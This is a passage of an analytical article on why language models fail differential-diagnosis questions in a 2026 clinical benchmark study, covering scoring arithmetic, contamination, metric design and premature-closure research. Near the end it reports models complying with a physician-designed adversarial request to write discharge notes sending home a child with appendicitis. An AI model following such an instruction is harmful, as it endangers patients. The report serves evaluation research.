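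Google and Anthropic both said their tools encourage users to consult professionals, according to AI Directory, a website that summarized the Financial Times's coverage. OpenAI's policy prohibits using its services for medical advice that requires a license unless a professional is involved. The Inquirer reports that OpenAI has been working with more than 250 doctors to improve its latest model's answers, partly so that the model recognizes uncertainty better and asks more follow-up questions.

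As written, these policies are close to what Rao and colleagues recommend. The researchers object to the marketing, citing OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's healthcare announcement, both from January 2026, as examples of companies promoting these systems for clinical use with patients. Requiring a professional to check the answer does little for someone who uses a chatbot instead of seeing a professional.

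### Where the readings part

The disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. How much of the gap comes from the scoring and the form of the questions? If most failed lists were nearly right, all sides have less to explain.
2. Do the models really narrow too soon? The authors' reading requires lists that are too short, while Succi's stroke example and the German trainees' worry both involve lists that are too long.
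3. How do doctors do at the same stage, with the same information? The authors assume they do better, and Parsons cites evidence that they may not.
4. Do reasoning, tools and newer models change the result? They should if the study measured a baseline, and should help much less if Succi is right about the architecture.

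## How much of the gap comes from the questions and the scoring

The failure rate counts an answer as a failure if it contains a single mistake, and a model has more chances to make one on a question with many options. Part of the gap between the differential and the final diagnosis would therefore appear even if the models were equally good at both.

### How small errors add up

If a model judges each of a question's n options correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right with probability pⁿ. With eight options and p = 0.80, that probability is about 0.17, so the model fails about 83% of the questions even though it judges four in five conditions correctly. On questions with a single answer, a model that is right 90% of the time fails only 10%.

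These invented numbers come close to both of the study's headline figures, although they assume a difference in reliability of only ten percentage points.

The article's main text does not give the number of options in the Manual's differential questions, so eight is an assumption. The table shows the failure rate for other combinations.

| Individual options judged correctly | 5 options | 8 options | 10 options |
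|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 76% | 90% | 94% |
| 80% | 67% | 83% | 89% |
| 90% | 41% | 57% | 65% |
| 95% | 23% | 34% | 40% |

Even someone who was right about 95% of individual conditions would fail a third of the eight-option questions.

The table treats mistakes on different options as independent, which is a simplification. A model that overlooks a breathless patient's swollen legs may leave both heart failure and kidney disease off its list, and some cases are harder than others throughout. When mistakes cluster like this, the same number of mistakes affects fewer lists, so the true failure rate for a given p would be somewhat lower than in the table. A failure rate above 80% would then require longer lists of options or a p slightly below 0.80. The reported accuracy of about 75% on the differential is compatible with the lower p.

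The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from the format. The best models failed 9% of final-diagnosis questions. If they had judged each condition on an eight-option list with the same 91% reliability, they would have failed 53% of the lists, a gap of 44 points with no difference in reliability. They actually failed at least 80% of the differential questions, a gap of at least 71 points. On these assumptions, the format accounts for roughly half of the gap, perhaps a little more, and at least 27 points need another explanation. The comparison is loose because picking one disease from a list is a different kind of decision from keeping or dropping a single condition.

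### What remains with partial credit

Partial credit removes much of this penalty, because a list with one mistake still earns most of the marks. The overall accuracy of 81% to 90% depends on it. Without partial credit, the best models could have scored at most 20% on the differential and about 91% on everything else, since the final diagnosis had the lowest failure rate of the five question types. About 30 of the 258 questions were on the differential, so overall accuracy could have been no more than 83%. The weakest models, which failed nearly 40% of final-diagnosis questions, could have reached only about 55%.

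Even with partial credit, the models were about 21 points less accurate on the differential than on the final diagnosis. The multiplication above does not explain that difference. The models may have lacked information, reasoned badly about what they had, or disagreed with the answer key.

The 21-point gap also partly reflects the scoring, because partial credit works differently on the two kinds of question. The next table gives the marks for three imperfect answers to an example question about a patient who turns out to have heart failure. The question has eight options, five of them correct, and all three answers include heart failure. Recall is the share of the correct options that the model picked, precision is the share of its picks that were correct, and F1 combines the two. Chai and Zomorrodi used recall as their main measure and reported the other two in a supplement.

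| Rule | Three correct, none wrong | Five correct, one wrong | All eight options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recall | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 100% | 83% | 63% |
| F1 | 75% | 91% | 77% |
| Correct decisions about options | 75% | 88% | 63% |
| True disease on the list | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Recall, precision and F1 are all the same on a question where the model picks one option and only one is right. Switching between them can therefore change the differential score by tens of points without changing the final-diagnosis score. The size of the gap depends on the choice of measure, and Rao and colleagues do not give their formula.

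Partial credit could also make the gap look too small. If the 2026 marking still gave a point for each correct decision about an option, as in 2023, a model that tossed a coin for every condition would average 50% on the differential. Guessing on a single-answer question with five options, marked right or wrong, would average 20%, so 75% accuracy on the differential would be less impressive than 75% on the final diagnosis.

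Chai and Zomorrodi used the same Manual with different marking and also found a gap. GPT-4o averaged 71.1% on the differential, and all three of their models were nearly perfect on the final diagnosis. So the gap does not depend on the Mass General Brigham marking rules. But the weakest stage in their test was choosing diagnostic tests, where GPT-4o scored 30.8%, whereas in the 2026 study testing scored 8 points higher than the differential.

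They set aside about 30% of the cases as worked examples, preferring those the model had answered exactly right, so the two GPT-4o percentages come from the remaining cases, which were harder. They also supplied the correct answers to earlier steps, which must have helped with the final diagnosis. The order of the two weakest stages seems to depend on the test setup, but the final diagnosis scored highest in both studies.

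A cleaner comparison changes only the information and keeps the task and scoring the same. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, a 2026 study of outpatients with low back pain, comes close to this. In the first phase, the models had only the patient's chief complaint, and their differential lists had average agreement scores of 1.27 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 1.34 for ChatGPT 5.1. In the second phase, with more information, both averaged just over 2.0, an improvement of about one standard deviation. Some cases were dropped after a model triaged them wrongly, so the two phases do not cover exactly the same patients. Even so, the result suggests that early lists are worse partly because the models have less information, even when the scoring stays the same.

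### Matching the key or including the disease

In most tests of differential diagnosis, the researcher asks a model for, say, ten possible conditions and checks whether the patient's actual disease is among them, not whether the model's answer matches a complete list.

Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues did this at a Japanese university hospital for *Diagnostic Accuracy of Differential-Diagnosis Lists Generated by Generative Pretrained Transformer 3 Chatbot* (2023). Doctors wrote 30 vignettes about ten common complaints such as fever, cough and dizziness. Each contained only a history and a physical examination with vital signs, much like the early stage of an MSD case. The researchers asked ChatGPT for the "top ten suspected illnesses". The correct diagnosis was on the list in 28 of the 30 cases (93%), among the first five in 25, and first in 16 (53%).

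In the Japanese test, run on January 5, 2023, ChatGPT scored 93% at listing possible diagnoses before any test results. The January 9 version scored 60.3% on the differential in the Mass General Brigham group's first study. The chatbot was almost the same, so its score depended on the cases and the marking. The Japanese cases were typical presentations that the doctors expected medical students to solve, so the marking doesn't explain the whole difference. But it does change what the 93% means, because ChatGPT could fill eight places on its list with poor suggestions and still get full marks.

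Checking whether the list includes the true disease also reverses the gap found under the 2026 failure rate, where the differential was much harder than the final diagnosis. A list that includes the model's top diagnosis can't do worse than that diagnosis alone. *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions* (2024) tested ChatGPT-3.5 on forty published case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Its lists, which averaged seven conditions, included the true diagnosis in 17 cases. When asked to narrow each list to the most likely condition, it named the right one in 11 of those cases and left it out in the other six.

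Researchers still use this method. *Performance of Microsoft Copilot in the Diagnostic Process of Pulmonary Embolism* (2025) is about blood clots in the lung, which doctors can easily miss. The researchers gave Copilot the history, vital signs and examination findings from published cases, without laboratory results or scans, and asked for ten diagnoses in order of likelihood.

Neither approach measures clinical usefulness well by itself. If a patient has a clot in the lung, the model's list needs to include it, and the patient would not be much worse off if the list also included bronchitis. A failure rate based on complete agreement counts adding bronchitis and omitting the clot as equally bad. A check for the true disease doesn't penalize adding bronchitis, but it also doesn't penalize omitting a clot whenever the patient turns out to have something else, even though a careful doctor would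 have considered one. Chai and Zomorrodi acknowledge that their partial-credit score has a similar weakness, and call for measures that give more weight to dangerous omissions.

### Whether experts would agree with the key

The failure rate depends on each question having one correct set of conditions. Outright errors are probably rare in a peer-reviewed source, but the standard leaves room for judgment. A history and an examination rule out very few conditions with certainty, so a reader has to decide how unlikely a condition must be before removing it from the list, and the questions do not give a threshold.

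In Merck Manuals' *Chest Pain in 74-Yr-Old Man*, for example, the patient's pain returns towards the end of the examination. It resembles his earlier episodes during exertion but may be more severe, and his pulse is 105. A heart attack clearly belongs on the list. Doctors could disagree about a clot in the lung, which might explain the fast pulse but fits the earlier episodes less well. Limiting the list to common or dangerous conditions helps a little, but Merck Manuals' *Dyspnea and Back Pain in a 24-yr-old Man* omits that limit, so a rare and harmless condition should count there too if it fits.

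Hirosawa and colleagues' study contains some evidence on how far doctors agree. For each of the 30 vignettes, two doctors who had not written it each listed five possible diagnoses independently. They agreed on 88 of 150 places, or 59%. The correct diagnosis was on 59 of their 60 lists, but they agreed on only about half of the other conditions.

So two doctors from one department, looking at typical cases, nearly always included the right disease but often disagreed about the alternatives. If one doctor's list had been the answer key, the other would have failed many questions under an all-or-nothing rule. They would probably have agreed more on the MSD questions, because choosing from printed options leaves less room for variation than writing down any five diseases. The result suggests that imperfect agreement with a list of alternatives is normal among competent doctors, but it does not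 show that the Manual's keys are wrong.

An easy, direct check would be to have several experienced doctors answer the 30 or so differential questions without seeing the answer key. If their answers matched the key nine times out of ten, the models' failures would be hard to blame on the questions. If they matched only a third of the time, the failure rate of more than 80% would reflect the questions as much as the models.

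Some newer benchmarks base their correct answers on outside sources. Clinical experts wrote the multiple-choice questions in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) from current guidelines and checked each answer against the recommendation behind it. This works well when a guideline covers the question, but it is harder for a differential diagnosis because guidelines rarely settle which conditions a doctor should still consider for a particular patient.

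### Mistakes in the marking

Marking errors also accumulate across options. Suppose a medical student correctly matches a model's reply to each of the Manual's options 98% of the time. On a question with eight options, the student will make at least one mistake on 15% of the replies. Most mistakes would make a perfect list count as a failure, but few would make a faulty list count as perfect. Marking errors therefore raise the failure rate, more for long lists than for single answers.

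The effect is too small to explain the result. If students had wrongly failed 15% of the perfect lists, a true success rate of 23 or 24% would have been recorded as 20%. The true failure rate would still have been above 75%.

A misunderstanding shared by the students could matter more. Models often write a paragraph about a condition and call it possible but unlikely, and the student has to decide whether that counts as selecting it. If all nine students followed the same strict or lenient rule, the scores could be consistent between runs, as they were, and still be too high or too low overall. A second student using the same rules would not have caught this, but a doctor judging the replies independently might have.

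In *ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis Lists for Complex Case–Derived Clinical Vignettes* (Hirosawa, Kawamura and colleagues, 2023), two doctors evaluated every list and discussed their disagreements. They accepted a diagnosis if it was close enough to the true one to lead to prompt and appropriate treatment. That standard allows differences in wording that don't affect the patient. It would need some adapting for a list of alternatives, because the patient doesn't have most of the conditions on it.

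Rao and colleagues relied on people because they believe results are less realistic and less valid when language models write the cases and scoring rules, a practice they criticize in other benchmarks. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* uses an automated grader, but compares it with physicians and tests whether longer replies earn higher scores. Reply length could also affect scores in the MSD test, since a longer reply mentions more conditions and gives the student more to interpret.

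### Cases the models may have seen before

Rao and colleagues reported in 2023 that 34 of the 36 MSD vignettes were online by September 2021, when ChatGPT's training data ended. A Google Sites page, *默沙東MSD01-36*, also reproduces the opening histories of many of them, including that of the 49-year-old woman with chest pain. A developer who excluded the Manual's website could still have collected the text elsewhere.

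Studies of other cases give mixed evidence on how much better models do on material that may have been in their training data. *Language Models And A Second Opinion Use Case* (2024) refers to research in which models did worse on medical exam questions from outside their training period. Hirosawa, Kawamura and colleagues expected a similar effect with their 52 case reports, but ChatGPT did not do significantly better on freely available reports than on the rest, or on reports from before 2021 than on those from 2022. *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's test performance and clinical diagnostic accuracy* (2024) found no significant difference between 54 older case reports and nine newer ones. Both studies had so few cases that they could have missed a moderate effect.

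Exposure to the cases during training may have widened the gap by raising scores more for the final diagnosis than for the differential. The final diagnosis is a single name, and anyone who discusses or reposts a case is likely to mention it. They are less likely to include the full set of correct options for the differential. The Manual marks answers on interactive pages, which software that collects web text for training may not fill in. The models could therefore have learned which disease a patient had without learning the approved list of alternatives.

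The models failed too often on the differential to have reliably memorized its answer keys, but they may still have recognized the cases. Researchers could test this by changing case details so that a different disease is correct, or by writing new cases after a model's training has ended.

Researchers can more easily stop a model from looking up an answer than remove that answer from its training. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes Dr. CaBot, a diagnostic system that searches the medical literature, and reports that the abstracts of the test cases were excluded from its database. Rao and colleagues similarly disabled web search, but they could not control what the companies had used for training.

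### What the PrIME-LLM score adds

The PrIME-LLM score is the area of a model's five-sided accuracy chart as a share of a perfect model's. The five axes of the chart are 72 degrees apart. Two neighboring accuracies, a and b, form a triangle with the center, and its area is ½ab sin 72°. For a perfect model, each of the five triangles has an area of ½ sin 72°. The common factor cancels out, which leaves a simple formula:

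PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

Suppose, as an illustration roughly in line with the study's results, that a model has accuracies of 0.75 on the differential, 0.80 on testing, 0.95 on the final diagnosis, 0.88 on management and 0.92 on miscellaneous questions. The five products of adjacent accuracies add up to 3.696, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.739. This is almost exactly the square of the average accuracy, which is 0.86 squared, or 0.740.

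The PrIME-LLM score separates the models more than accuracy does, mostly because it has an effect similar to squaring. Average PrIME-LLM scores ran from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, a spread of 14 points, while overall accuracy ran from 0.81 to 0.90, a spread of 9. Squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, which are 15 points apart. Rao and colleagues conclude that accuracy obscures differences that their score reveals, but squaring numbers in this range spreads them out without adding information about the models.

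The ranking hardly changes either. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the PrIME-LLM score and overall accuracy, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This mainly shows that anyone choosing a model would reach nearly the same conclusion from accuracy alone, though the researchers cite the figure in support of the new score.

The PrIME-LLM score penalizes uneven performance only slightly. Peter Attia MD describes a model that does well in most areas, scores 50% in one and still averages 85%, and suggests that its PrIME-LLM score would reveal the problem. If the other four accuracies are equal, each must be 93.75%, and the model scores 0.715. A model with 85% in all five areas scores 0.723, a difference of less than 0.01. A reader would learn far more from the lowest of the five accuracies.

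The order of the axes also has a small effect on the score, because the formula multiplies each accuracy only by its neighbors. With the illustrative values above, rearranging the axes moves the score between 0.735 and 0.741. This difference doesn't reflect the model's medical ability, and it would grow if the five accuracies were further apart.

The article is inconsistent about which model scored lowest. It names Gemini 1.5 Flash in the abstract and in the score range, but its results section also says Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest PrIME-LLM scores. Many of the differences between the top models (Grok 4, GPT-5, GPT-4.5, Claude 4.5 Opus and the two Gemini 3.0 models) were not statistically significant.

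## Whether the models settle on one answer too early

Rao and colleagues interpret their scores as a sign of premature closure, but their article doesn't report how many options the models selected on the differential questions, or how many lists failed because they missed a condition rather than included an extra one. The supplementary tables mentioned in the article cover the models, their scores, the regressions and the failure rates, but apparently not list length.

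A model can fail by selecting too few diagnoses or by adding a wrong one, and only the first could be a sign of premature closure. For example, if the answer key for a breathless patient contains heart failure, asthma, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung, a model fails if it selects only heart failure or if it selects all four and adds a broken rib.

The models are unlikely to have given single answers to these questions, because their accuracy averaged about 75%. If a question has eight options and five are correct, a model that picks one correct option scores 20% when only correct picks count, or 50% when it also gets credit for leaving out wrong options. A single correct pick would score 75% only under the second marking method, and only if three of the eight options were correct. The models probably selected several conditions in most cases and usually got one or two decisions wrong.

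Some known errors are the opposite of settling too early. In the group's 2023 test, Rao and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes refused to give any diagnosis and sometimes recommended unnecessary tests. In the blog post *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the physician allenlimd writes that one scoring rubric in a different study has 22 items and no penalty for wrong or excessive tests, so a model that lists everything earns most of the points. That rubric covers patient management, but scoring a differential this way could also reward listing everything.

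Even a short list would not prove that a model had stopped considering alternatives. It may have wrongly ruled out asthma based on the examination. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark of patients with several conditions at once, warns that researchers can't infer a model's internal state from any one sign in its answers, such as a diagnosis that disappears from a later list. They can, however, test whether a model commits to an answer before the evidence justifies it.

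### How far new information should shift a judgment

A doctor who is considering several diagnoses still has to revise the probability of each one correctly when a new finding comes in. The correct revision follows Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each disease by the probability of the new finding in someone with that disease, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

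In an invented example, a breathless patient has a 50% chance of heart failure, a 30% chance of asthma and a 20% chance of a clot in the lung. The doctor then notices swollen legs, which occur in 60% of breathless patients with heart failure, 10% with asthma and 30% with a clot. Multiplying each starting chance by the matching rate gives 0.30, 0.03 and 0.06, which rescale to 77%, 8% and 15%. Heart failure is now by far the most likely diagnosis, but a clot is still likely enough to need checking. A model that answered "heart failure" and stopped considering a clot would be settling too early, even if heart failure turned out to be right.

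Script concordance tests, which medical schools have used for decades, measure how well people adjust their judgment to new information. The examinee reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, receives one new fact, and rates how it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from much less likely (−2) to much more likely (+2). The score depends on how closely the rating matches those of an expert panel.

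Liam McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions from ten medical datasets for *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a 2025 preprint. Some are about treatment decisions rather than diagnoses. Of the four models tested, GPT-4o scored highest, with 63.6%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lowest, with 54.4%. A later version in the journal NEJM AI covered ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 led with 67.8%, and DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5%. Such models usually score much higher on multiple-choice medical exams.

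The models chose the extreme ratings too often and failed to recognize when a new fact should not change anything. Only some of this overconfidence resembles premature closure. A model that jumps to +2 on a weak clue is settling on a diagnosis too fast, while one that jumps to −2 is giving up a diagnosis too easily, which is almost the opposite fault. According to ICT&Health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy also concluded that advanced models fail to update their conclusions when patient information changes, which is closer to what doctors mean by premature closure.

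The questions in that benchmark stand alone, so they can't show how an early judgment affects later ones. In *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to 194 cases from real emergency department notes. Each case has three to five possible diagnoses, and new evidence arrives in steps, such as a laboratory result followed by a scan. After each step, the model rates how the evidence affects a diagnosis and ranks all the possible diagnoses. Two emergency physicians rated each step independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

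The researchers measured each model's agreement with the physicians on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.69, and the small model Phi-4 scored 0.54. The models therefore usually moved in roughly the right direction. The two physicians who worked independently also differed, giving exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time.

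Mehandru and colleagues also found that the models' top-ranked diagnosis became less accurate as evidence accumulated. They think errors in the early rankings probably carried over into later ones, as anchoring (giving too much weight to a first impression) would predict. But when they gave the models all the evidence at once, with no earlier rankings to influence them, seven of the eight did worse than they had by the end of the step-by-step version. GPT-5.2, for example, named the right diagnosis in 61.3% of cases with everything at once and 69.6% in steps. The two tasks had different instructions, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest that working in steps made the models stick to their first guess.

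The models also differed in how often they changed their ratings. On the same cases, Claude 4.5 Thinking reported a change in likelihood 737 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash 318 times. If the first changes its ratings too often and the second too rarely, "premature closure" doesn't describe both models.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) measures narrowing more directly, by tracking the probabilities that a model assigns to a fixed set of diagnoses in 181 cases. In one condition, the evidence is ordered with hindsight, so the most useful facts come first. In the other, the evidence is chosen without knowledge of how the case ends.

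The measure of narrowing is entropy, which describes how widely the probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 bits when one diagnosis is certain, 1 bit when two diagnoses are equally likely, and 2 bits when four are. If a model suddenly settles on one answer, its entropy should fall sharply.

With the hindsight order, the first three facts raised the average probability of the right diagnosis by about 30 percentage points and cut entropy by 0.439 bits, and later facts changed little. With the prospective order, that probability rose more slowly over the first nine facts, and none of the changes in entropy was clearly different from zero. The model's uncertainty therefore stayed about the same on average, whereas premature closure would have reduced it. The model was not nearly certain from the start either, because entropy fell on the same cases in the hindsight condition.

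An average can hide cases in which the model wrongly became certain, if it became less certain in others. Still, the result suggests a different problem from premature closure. The model struggled to narrow its list at all when the facts it had were less useful.

### Questions where the right choice is not to answer

Some researchers test for overcommitment by removing the correct answer. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard benchmark based on US medical licensing exams, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. The researchers then compared each model's answers on the original and modified versions of those 68.

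| Model | Correct on the original questions | Correct on the modified questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the questions would do equally well on both versions, because the medicine hadn't changed. That may be too strict, because the modified version is harder for anyone. It requires ruling out every remaining option, while the original only requires finding the one that fits best. Still, the results show that models often pick a plausible wrong answer when they should reject all the options.

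The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* noted that the test did not include the latest reasoning models. Two of the same researchers later worked on a larger test with newer models. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions and 245 questions from AfriMed-QA, a similar benchmark. This time they told the models to select the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate.

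The five models still selected an answer about 70% of the time on average. On MedQA, the rate ranged from 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 81% for Claude Opus 4.7, with GPT-5.4 at 64%.

These rates are high, but the questions contained as much information about the patient as any exam question does, and only the list of answers was defective. The models tended to force a case to fit the available options. This is related to settling on a diagnosis too early, but a model could do it without settling too early.

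Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, looked more broadly at whether models recognize their own limits. Models with expert-level exam scores had significant gaps in recognizing what they didn't know. They also had difficulty adjusting their confidence and identifying questions that couldn't be answered with the information given.

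*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reanalyzes a benchmark of 1,373 questions using GPT-5.5 and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. It argues that abilities such as noticing that the right option is missing and noticing that a question is unanswerable are separate, so a model may have the first but not the second. If so, a poor result on a test of one ability would be weak evidence about the others.

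A model's stated confidence is a weak guide to when it should hold off on choosing an answer. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions and asked them to state how confident they were. Average confidence was only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, depending on the model.

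*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions written to provoke the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for sticking with a familiar solution when the problem calls for another. In one question, a patient who has no brain takes a blood thinner. In many textbook cases blood thinners lead to bleeding in the brain, but that answer is impossible for this patient. Just over half of the questions include the option to seek more information.

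The best model, DeepSeek R1, got 52% right, while five physicians averaged 66%. The researchers also asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and found that models often repeated the same wrong answers.

The questions expose fixation well, but the authors wrote them to be hard for models, so the scores don't measure how often fixation occurs with ordinary patients. The models also date from 2024 or shortly after.

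### When a model can wait or ask for more

The most direct test of premature closure lets the model decide when it has enough information. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) does this for psychiatry. The model reads a case one section at a time and can diagnose, request more information or abstain. Psychiatrists mark in advance the earliest section at which a diagnosis is justified, so the test can detect both diagnosing too early and asking for more information than needed.

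*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes a similar experiment, with ten candidate diagnoses and one new piece of evidence per turn. The model either waits or submits an answer, and its first answer ends the case. A model that is still waiting after the last piece of evidence gets no credit. In the MSD vignettes, the models could not choose between waiting and answering.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) gives examples of a model settling on a diagnosis too early when it has to request its own tests. In one case, the model immediately diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any laboratory work. The patient had acute leukemia, which a blood count would have revealed. In another, the model diagnosed a common type of lymphoma without requesting the genetic test that would have identified a more specific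 form.

A third patient had dark brown skin lesions. The model described this color as unusual for Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer that usually causes purplish lesions, and listed lymphoma of the skin as a possibility, but it still settled on Kaposi sarcoma. Its differential included a serious alternative, which it then gave too little weight. A model could therefore do well on the MSD differential question and still settle on one answer too early. These examples do not establish how common such errors are.

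Handler and colleagues measured how often models make a looser version of the same choice. They used 861 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians, and checked whether a model gave specific guidance when it should have asked a question, expressed uncertainty or sent the person to a doctor. The models made this mistake on 21% to 45% of the questions.

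The average combines very different rates. When a question lacked important context but contained no obvious sign of danger, the rate was 73% for GPT-5.4 and 96% for DeepSeek R1, with the other three models in between. When a question lacked context but included signs of an emergency, the rates were only 5% to 36%. So the models can hold back, but they seem to do it in response to alarming symptoms rather than missing information. They did worst on vague and apparently minor symptoms, which many people describe when they consult a chatbot.

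An example from Handler and colleagues shows how much their definition of premature closure differs from the one in the Mass General Brigham study. A patient described recurrent hand tremors with little context. Grok 3 replied with a detailed differential diagnosis and some interim advice, then recommended follow-up care. Handler and colleagues present this answer as premature closure, and it earned 8% of the available credit. When instructed to be cautious, Grok 3 mentioned possible causes only briefly and concentrated on getting the patient examined, which earned 75%. Rao and colleagues fault models for failing to produce a good differential, but Grok 3 lost credit here after producing a detailed one. The second answer may well have served the patient better, but the example provides no evidence about differentials that are too short.

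The researchers also used 191 questions that physicians had designed to push models into unsafe answers. In one, a five-year-old has classic signs of appendicitis, and the user tells the model to write notes sending the child home. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 complied, though some of the replies named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. Those replies failed because the model deferred to a bad instruction, not because it misdiagnosed the child.

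Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest failure rate when the correct option was missing, but the lowest on these adversarial questions, at 59%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when the correct option was missing but failed 77% of the adversarial questions. The ranking should have been more stable if all the tests measured a single tendency to settle on an answer too early. Automated judges scored the open-ended answers, though Handler and colleagues report that independent judges agreed well.

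Models can also lose uncertainty that somebody else has expressed. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, gave three models clinical documents to summarize or revise. The collection has 1,200 documents with 9,184 expressions of uncertainty, such as "possible pneumonia", sorted into five levels. The models often preserved the original wording less than half the time and had trouble distinguishing neighboring levels. This matters because a doctor may order a test for a possible pneumonia and start treatment for a definite one. These results are weaker evidence for premature closure, since the changed wording can also be less certain than the original.

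### What narrowing did in older tests

*Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions* reports an early experiment that tested listing possible diagnoses separately from choosing one. ChatGPT-3.5 included the right diagnosis in its first list in 17 of 40 hospital cases, but dropped it in six of those 17 when asked to narrow the list.

When it narrowed its list, ChatGPT therefore lost about a third of the correct diagnoses it had found. But in 23 of the 29 cases where it failed to name the right disease, the disease had never been on the list. The lists contained between three and 12 conditions, and their length seemed random to the researchers. They had also told the model to narrow its list, so the experiment can't show whether it would have done so by itself.

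Later models made much better lists of the same kind. The 2024 article cites a test in which GPT-4 listed the right diagnosis in 64% of cases and ranked it first in 39%. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1, tested on 143 published cases, listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% and ranked it first in 52%.

| Model | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis chosen or ranked first | Share of listed diagnoses chosen or ranked first |
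|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 42.5% | 27.5% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 39% | 61% |
| o1 | 78.3% | 52% | 66% |

The share in the last column hardly changed. Newer models seem to have improved by finding the right diagnosis more often, while choosing it from the candidates about as reliably as before. The cases differed between tests, and the extra diagnoses that newer models found were probably harder to rank, so their choices may have improved more than the column suggests. A doctor can also still see a diagnosis that the model ranks second, unlike one it has discarded.

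### Possible causes of early commitment

Most explanations concern how the models are trained. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text, and Kim and colleagues think this biases them toward familiar patterns, such as a blood thinner followed by a brain hemorrhage. Developers then tune the models to be useful, and McCoy told ICT&Health that some of this tuning has made overconfidence worse. Users may prefer a clear answer to a list of doubts, and a model that learns from their preferences would learn to give one. Handler and colleagues suggest that training material contains stronger cues about urgency than about missing information, which would explain why the models were more careful with alarming symptoms.

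These explanations are plausible, but the studies did not test them directly. They compared finished models, which differ in size, data and training all at once. A proper test would be to train two versions of the same model, rewarding one for giving a single confident answer and the other for expressing appropriate uncertainty, and compare how early each settles on one diagnosis.

Handler and colleagues tested a prompt telling each model to abstain when uncertain, ask for missing context and refuse unsafe requests. The prompt cut the average rate of answering questions with no correct option from about 70% to 48%. Four of the five models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on answerable questions. Grok 3's rate fell furthest on MedQA, from 75% to 29%, but its accuracy on answerable questions also dropped. On the HealthBench conversations, the prompt reduced inappropriate answers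 by only four to eight points.

Part of the models' tendency to settle on one answer early is therefore default behavior that a few sentences in the prompt can change. The rest could come from training, from the architecture that Succi blames, or from a prompt that wasn't good enough.

A model could also have anchored on its own earlier answers, because Rao and colleagues kept all of them in each new request. This can't explain most of the failures on the differential, because the differential question usually comes first, before the model has answered anything about the case. Anchoring should mainly hurt the later stages, but the models did best on the final diagnosis.

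Researchers could test whether a model's early answer affects its later ones by running the same case with that answer in the conversation, with it removed, and with a wrong answer in its place. *ER-Reason* comes closest to this test by comparing evidence given in steps with evidence given all at once, but it also changed the task. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, the only earlier actions in the conversation are decisions to wait, so a model's answering too soon can't be the result of a diagnosis it has already submitted.

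A model may also weigh the evidence badly. *MedClarify* (2026) notes that a model's confidence may not change in line with new findings, so it calculates the probabilities separately with Bayes' rule. Mehandru and colleagues gave models the physicians' explanations of why each finding mattered, without any new facts about the patient. With the explanations for every step so far, GPT-5.2 Thinking's final accuracy rose from 70% to 88%. The model already had the facts but had not used them well, although the researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from explanations that pointed toward the right diagnosis.

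### Whether this accounts for the failed lists

Several groups using different methods have found good evidence that language models, including some released in 2026, commit to an answer when they should hold back. The evidence that this caused the failures on the MSD differential questions is much weaker. In most of the direct tests, the mistake is answering at all, or choosing one answer over another. The MSD question asks for every condition that remains possible, so the model is not left to decide whether to name just one.

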